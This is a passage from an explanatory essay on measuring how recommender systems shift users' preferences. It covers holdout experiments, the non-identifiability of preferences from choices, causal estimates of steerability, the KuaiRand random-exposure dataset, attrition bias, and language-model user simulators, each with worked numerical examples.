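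Even when a holdout detects influence, it doesn't show which users changed. The result of 0.59 against 0.50 fits a population in which the clickers rose by 0.18 and nobody else changed. It also fits one in which half the users started at about 0.71, half started at about 0.29, and the first clip raised everyone by 0.09. Both populations produce every figure in the second column that the platform can observe. But without the first clip, the clickers' rate would have been 0.50 in the first population and 0.59 in the second.

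The average effect of a policy on users' preferences may be enough to decide whether it influences people too much. To serve each person's natural preferences, however, the platform has to know what that person would have wanted without the policy. It can get closer by comparing exposed and held-out users who gave the same answers when they signed up, but this only gives an average for each smaller group and doesn't show how people within the group differ.

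### Why choices don't determine preferences

The figures so far are probabilities of clicking. To infer from them what a person values, a platform needs a model of how people choose, which it can't derive from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value of each action to her, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. They imagine an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, by defining a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

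Ana may choose outrage clips because she likes them, because she chooses badly, or because she values nothing and picks clips by reflex. All three explanations predict the same choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour doesn't tell us her preferences. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the reflex account contains almost nothing else, so it is among the simplest. Reversing both the values and the planner in a reasonable account produces another that is about as simple but attributes the opposite preferences to her. Part of their argument is informal, because they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language. They conclude that we need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's values or rationality that we can't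 deduce from her behaviour.

People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Nobody would seriously propose that Ana hates every clip she picks, but other explanations of her choices are harder to rule out. Suppose a slate offers her clips and history films in equal shares, and the chance that she picks a clip rises from 60 to 80 percent. In the choice model introduced earlier, this chance depends on β multiplied by the difference in value between the two items, and that product has risen from 0.41 to 1.39. The difference in value may have more than tripled while β stayed at 1. It is also possible that the difference stayed at 1 and β more than tripled, in which case she likes clips no more than before but picks them more consistently, perhaps because she is less distracted.

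Both explanations predict Ana's choices from these slates equally well, but only the first involves a change in her preferences. A platform that penalised such changes would therefore treat the two cases differently. Her choices from slates with other items might help distinguish the explanations, since a rise in β would make all her choices more consistent. But that test assumes that β is the same for every kind of item.

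Carroll and colleagues considered learning both the choice model and the rules of preference change from the log. An existing algorithm does something similar, but it requires that a person's internal state change linearly and that the designer know how many dimensions that state has. Carroll and colleagues expect neither condition to hold for real users, and they consider it almost necessary to assume a known choice model.

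Even with the right choice model, different beliefs about someone's preferences can lead to the same prediction. A network that predicts a click with probability 0.5 may represent the user as certainly indifferent, or as equally likely to be keen or uninterested. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not find that it caused trouble in their simulation. They restricted the network's beliefs to combinations of a few bell-shaped curves, which was enough to recover the simulated preferences well.

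### Testing an estimate of another past

In the test described earlier, Carroll and colleagues' estimator worked despite moderate errors in β, which seemed to affect its estimates of initial preferences even less. But the simulated users still picked items according to the exponential rule that the estimator assumed, so the test didn't cover users who click on whatever is at the top of the list, or who watch the next video because it has started. A platform could reject choice models that predict choices badly, but this wouldn't help it decide between two that predict equally well, as in Ana's case.

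The simulated log was also easier to learn from than a platform's log would be. Random policies chose its slates without regard to users' earlier choices, so the log had no data feedback loop. In an ordinary log, later slates depend on earlier clicks, which can mislead a network that infers initial preferences by predicting a user's first choice from her later record. In the example with two sessions, everyone who saw a second clip had clicked on the first, so a network could predict those first choices perfectly from the second slate without learning anything about the users' tastes. If its certainty about the click were then taken as evidence of preference, all of these users would appear to have been extremely keen from the start.

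To check the counterfactual estimates, Carroll and colleagues gave the simulated users alternative histories with random recommendations and compared the resulting preferences with the estimates. These estimates were less accurate than the others, which they think is because the method starts from an imperfect estimate of initial preferences and because the random policy differed from those in the training data. A platform couldn't run this check because each real user has only one history.

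### Public data with random exposure

Researchers outside a company usually can't run a holdout, but they can use data in which a platform showed some items at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection of the video log mentioned earlier and compares it with older datasets. To study how a person changes, researchers need to follow the same user and know the order of events. Of the datasets below, only KuaiRand allows both.

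| Dataset | Responses to randomly chosen items | Identifies each user | Records times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 54,000 | Yes | No |
| Coat | 4,640 | Yes | No |
| Yahoo! R6A | 45,811,883 | No | Yes |
| Open Bandit | 2,691,861 | No | Yes |
| KuaiRand | 1,186,059 | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese video app Kuaishou inserted the random videos over about two weeks without telling users. The researchers recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time. The random videos show how people respond to items the recommender would not have chosen for them. The log in the two-session example lacked this information for people who ignored the first clip.

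The randomly inserted videos are much less informative about how recommendations influence users' tastes. Users in the dataset saw an average of 43 random videos each, and the full log has about 270 ordinary interactions for every random one. Each insertion is a small experiment, since chance decided whether someone saw a cooking video or a football video. A researcher could compare how the two groups responded to later random cooking videos. But one video among hundreds is unlikely to have a measurable effect on taste. If it did, part of the effect could come from other cooking videos that the recommender added after a user watched the first one.

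Gao and colleagues also removed everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which left 27,285 of more than 200,000 users. This made testing more reliable but probably excluded many people who rarely used the app or stopped using it during the experiment. The ordinary recommender still chose most of the videos for the remaining users, so the data contain no group without it.

### Estimating influence without randomisation

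In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) ask when an outsider could measure a platform's influence from ordinary data alone. They define the "steerability of consumption" as how much average consumption would change if someone switched the platform from one action to another. In a video recommender, consumption could be the hours a person spends on each kind of video in a week, and the action could be how many of each kind the platform recommends to her.

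If a platform always makes the same recommendations to people with the same viewing history, an outsider never sees what happens when two such people get different recommendations. Cheng and colleagues get around this by modelling how viewing and recommendations change over time:

consumptionₜ = f(consumptionₜ₋₁) + g(actionₜ₋₁) + shockₜ

actionₜ = h(consumptionₜ) + r(actionₜ₋₁)

A shock is a change in viewing that neither past viewing nor past recommendations caused, such as a burst of interest in cryptocurrency when the price of Bitcoin rises. The function g is the effect of recommendations, which the outsider wants to know. The function r is included because platforms often avoid changing recommendations too abruptly.

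Suppose two people each watched four hours of cryptocurrency videos last week. The platform recommended ten such videos to the first person that week and six to the second, because the first had watched far more the week before. This week the first person watches four hours again and the second watches 3.2. Since their viewing last week was the same, the model attributes the 0.8-hour difference to the four extra recommendations, or 0.2 hours for each.

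Cheng and colleagues prove that this kind of comparison identifies steerability if there were shocks in both of the preceding periods and the platform responds to changes in viewing. The earlier shock makes recommendations differ between people whose latest viewing is the same. One shock is not enough in general, because the latest viewing may then completely determine the recommendations. In a linear version of the model, one shock can be enough if the outsider sees a longer history. Because the method needs shocks, Cheng and colleagues advise auditors to use data from just after unexpected events.

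An auditor may be able to check from the platform's design whether it responds in the required way. The assumption that only the latest period directly affects the next one is more doubtful when studying preferences. In the example, the woman's heavy viewing two weeks ago may have given her a lasting interest in cryptocurrency. Part of the extra 0.8 hours would then come from that interest, and the method would wrongly attribute it to last week's recommendations.

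Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-standing interests in the description of a person's current state, such as her long-term share of clicks in each category. But the more a researcher includes, the harder it is to find comparable people who received different recommendations. Cheng and colleagues show a similar problem with data on avocado sales, where price takes the place of the platform's action. They divided prices and sales into high and low, then compared periods with the same recent sales history but different prices. When they matched on one earlier period, they could make every comparison they needed. When they matched on nine, the data contained 145 different sales histories, 73 of which never occurred with a high price.

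A user's viewing history is far more varied than nine high or low numbers. An analysis that uses only a short history can miss slow changes in taste, but using a longer one can leave no comparable cases. Steerability also measures what people consume, and they may consume more of something only because the system shows it to them.

### Influence over months and missing users

Holding some users out of the recommender for a single session measures only that session's effect. To measure influence that builds up over months, a platform would need a long holdout that starts when people join, as in the year-long trial proposed earlier. The measured effect would be relative to whatever the platform showed those users instead.

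Long holdouts also lose people. Suppose that tastes are fixed, and that keen users click on outrage clips at a rate of 0.8 and other users at 0.2. A platform withholds the clips for a year from 1,000 new users, half of them keen, and shows them to a similar group. In the holdout, 200 of the 500 keen users get bored and leave, while nobody leaves the exposed group. When the platform then shows clips to everyone who is left, the holdout clicks at a rate of 0.425 and the exposed group at 0.50. Comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that a year of clips had raised people's interest by 0.075.

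The platform could reduce this bias by paying people to take the final test even if they have left. It would have to persuade most of those who left, since the ones who came back might differ from the ones who didn't.

### Simulated users

When no experiment is available, researchers often simulate users. Dean and colleagues point out that the simulators used to train recommenders often simplify how recommendations affect viewers, and most treat the available content as fixed. In their 2025 review, Stoecker and colleagues found that the field has few shared simulators, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

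More recent simulators learn from recorded behaviour instead of following rules written by hand. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *AlignUSER*, train a language model to act as a user of a shopping or film site:

1. The model learns to predict which page will follow each action.
2. For each recorded human choice, it generates three other actions the person might plausibly have taken, and the researchers obtain the pages those actions would lead to.
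3. It writes an explanation of why the person's actual choice was better and suited her more.
4. Training then teaches it to produce both the explanation and the choice.

In one test, each simulated user received 20 films and had to identify which ones the corresponding real person had interacted with. When the person had interacted with half of the films, the simulated users were right about 82 percent of the time.

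The alternative actions that Bougie and colleagues call counterfactual show where a different click would have led on the site, not what the person would have wanted after a different year of recommendations. The method also assumes that people's choices suit them, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If someone clicked on an outrage clip and regretted it, the model would still learn from an explanation of why the clip was right for them.

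Simulated users trained on the two-session log could reproduce the click rates of 0.50 and 0.68 perfectly, whichever population the log came from. If a researcher then removed the first clip and ran the simulation again, the result would depend on something other than the log, perhaps the model's design or what the language model had learned from other text about how people change. That text could contain useful information missing from the log. But Bougie and colleagues' tests mostly measure how well the simulated users match recorded behaviour and how human they seem to another language model, so the tests don't show whether simulated users would change as real people do.

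A holdout would allow a more demanding test. Researchers could train simulated users on the log alone and record their predictions for the holdout and exposed groups before running the experiment. In the example, a simulation with fixed tastes would predict 0.50 for both groups, while one in which clicking raises interest would predict 0.50 for the holdout and 0.59 for the exposed group. A correct prediction of 0.59 would be good evidence that the simulation captured the average influence, though it could still be wrong about which users had changed.
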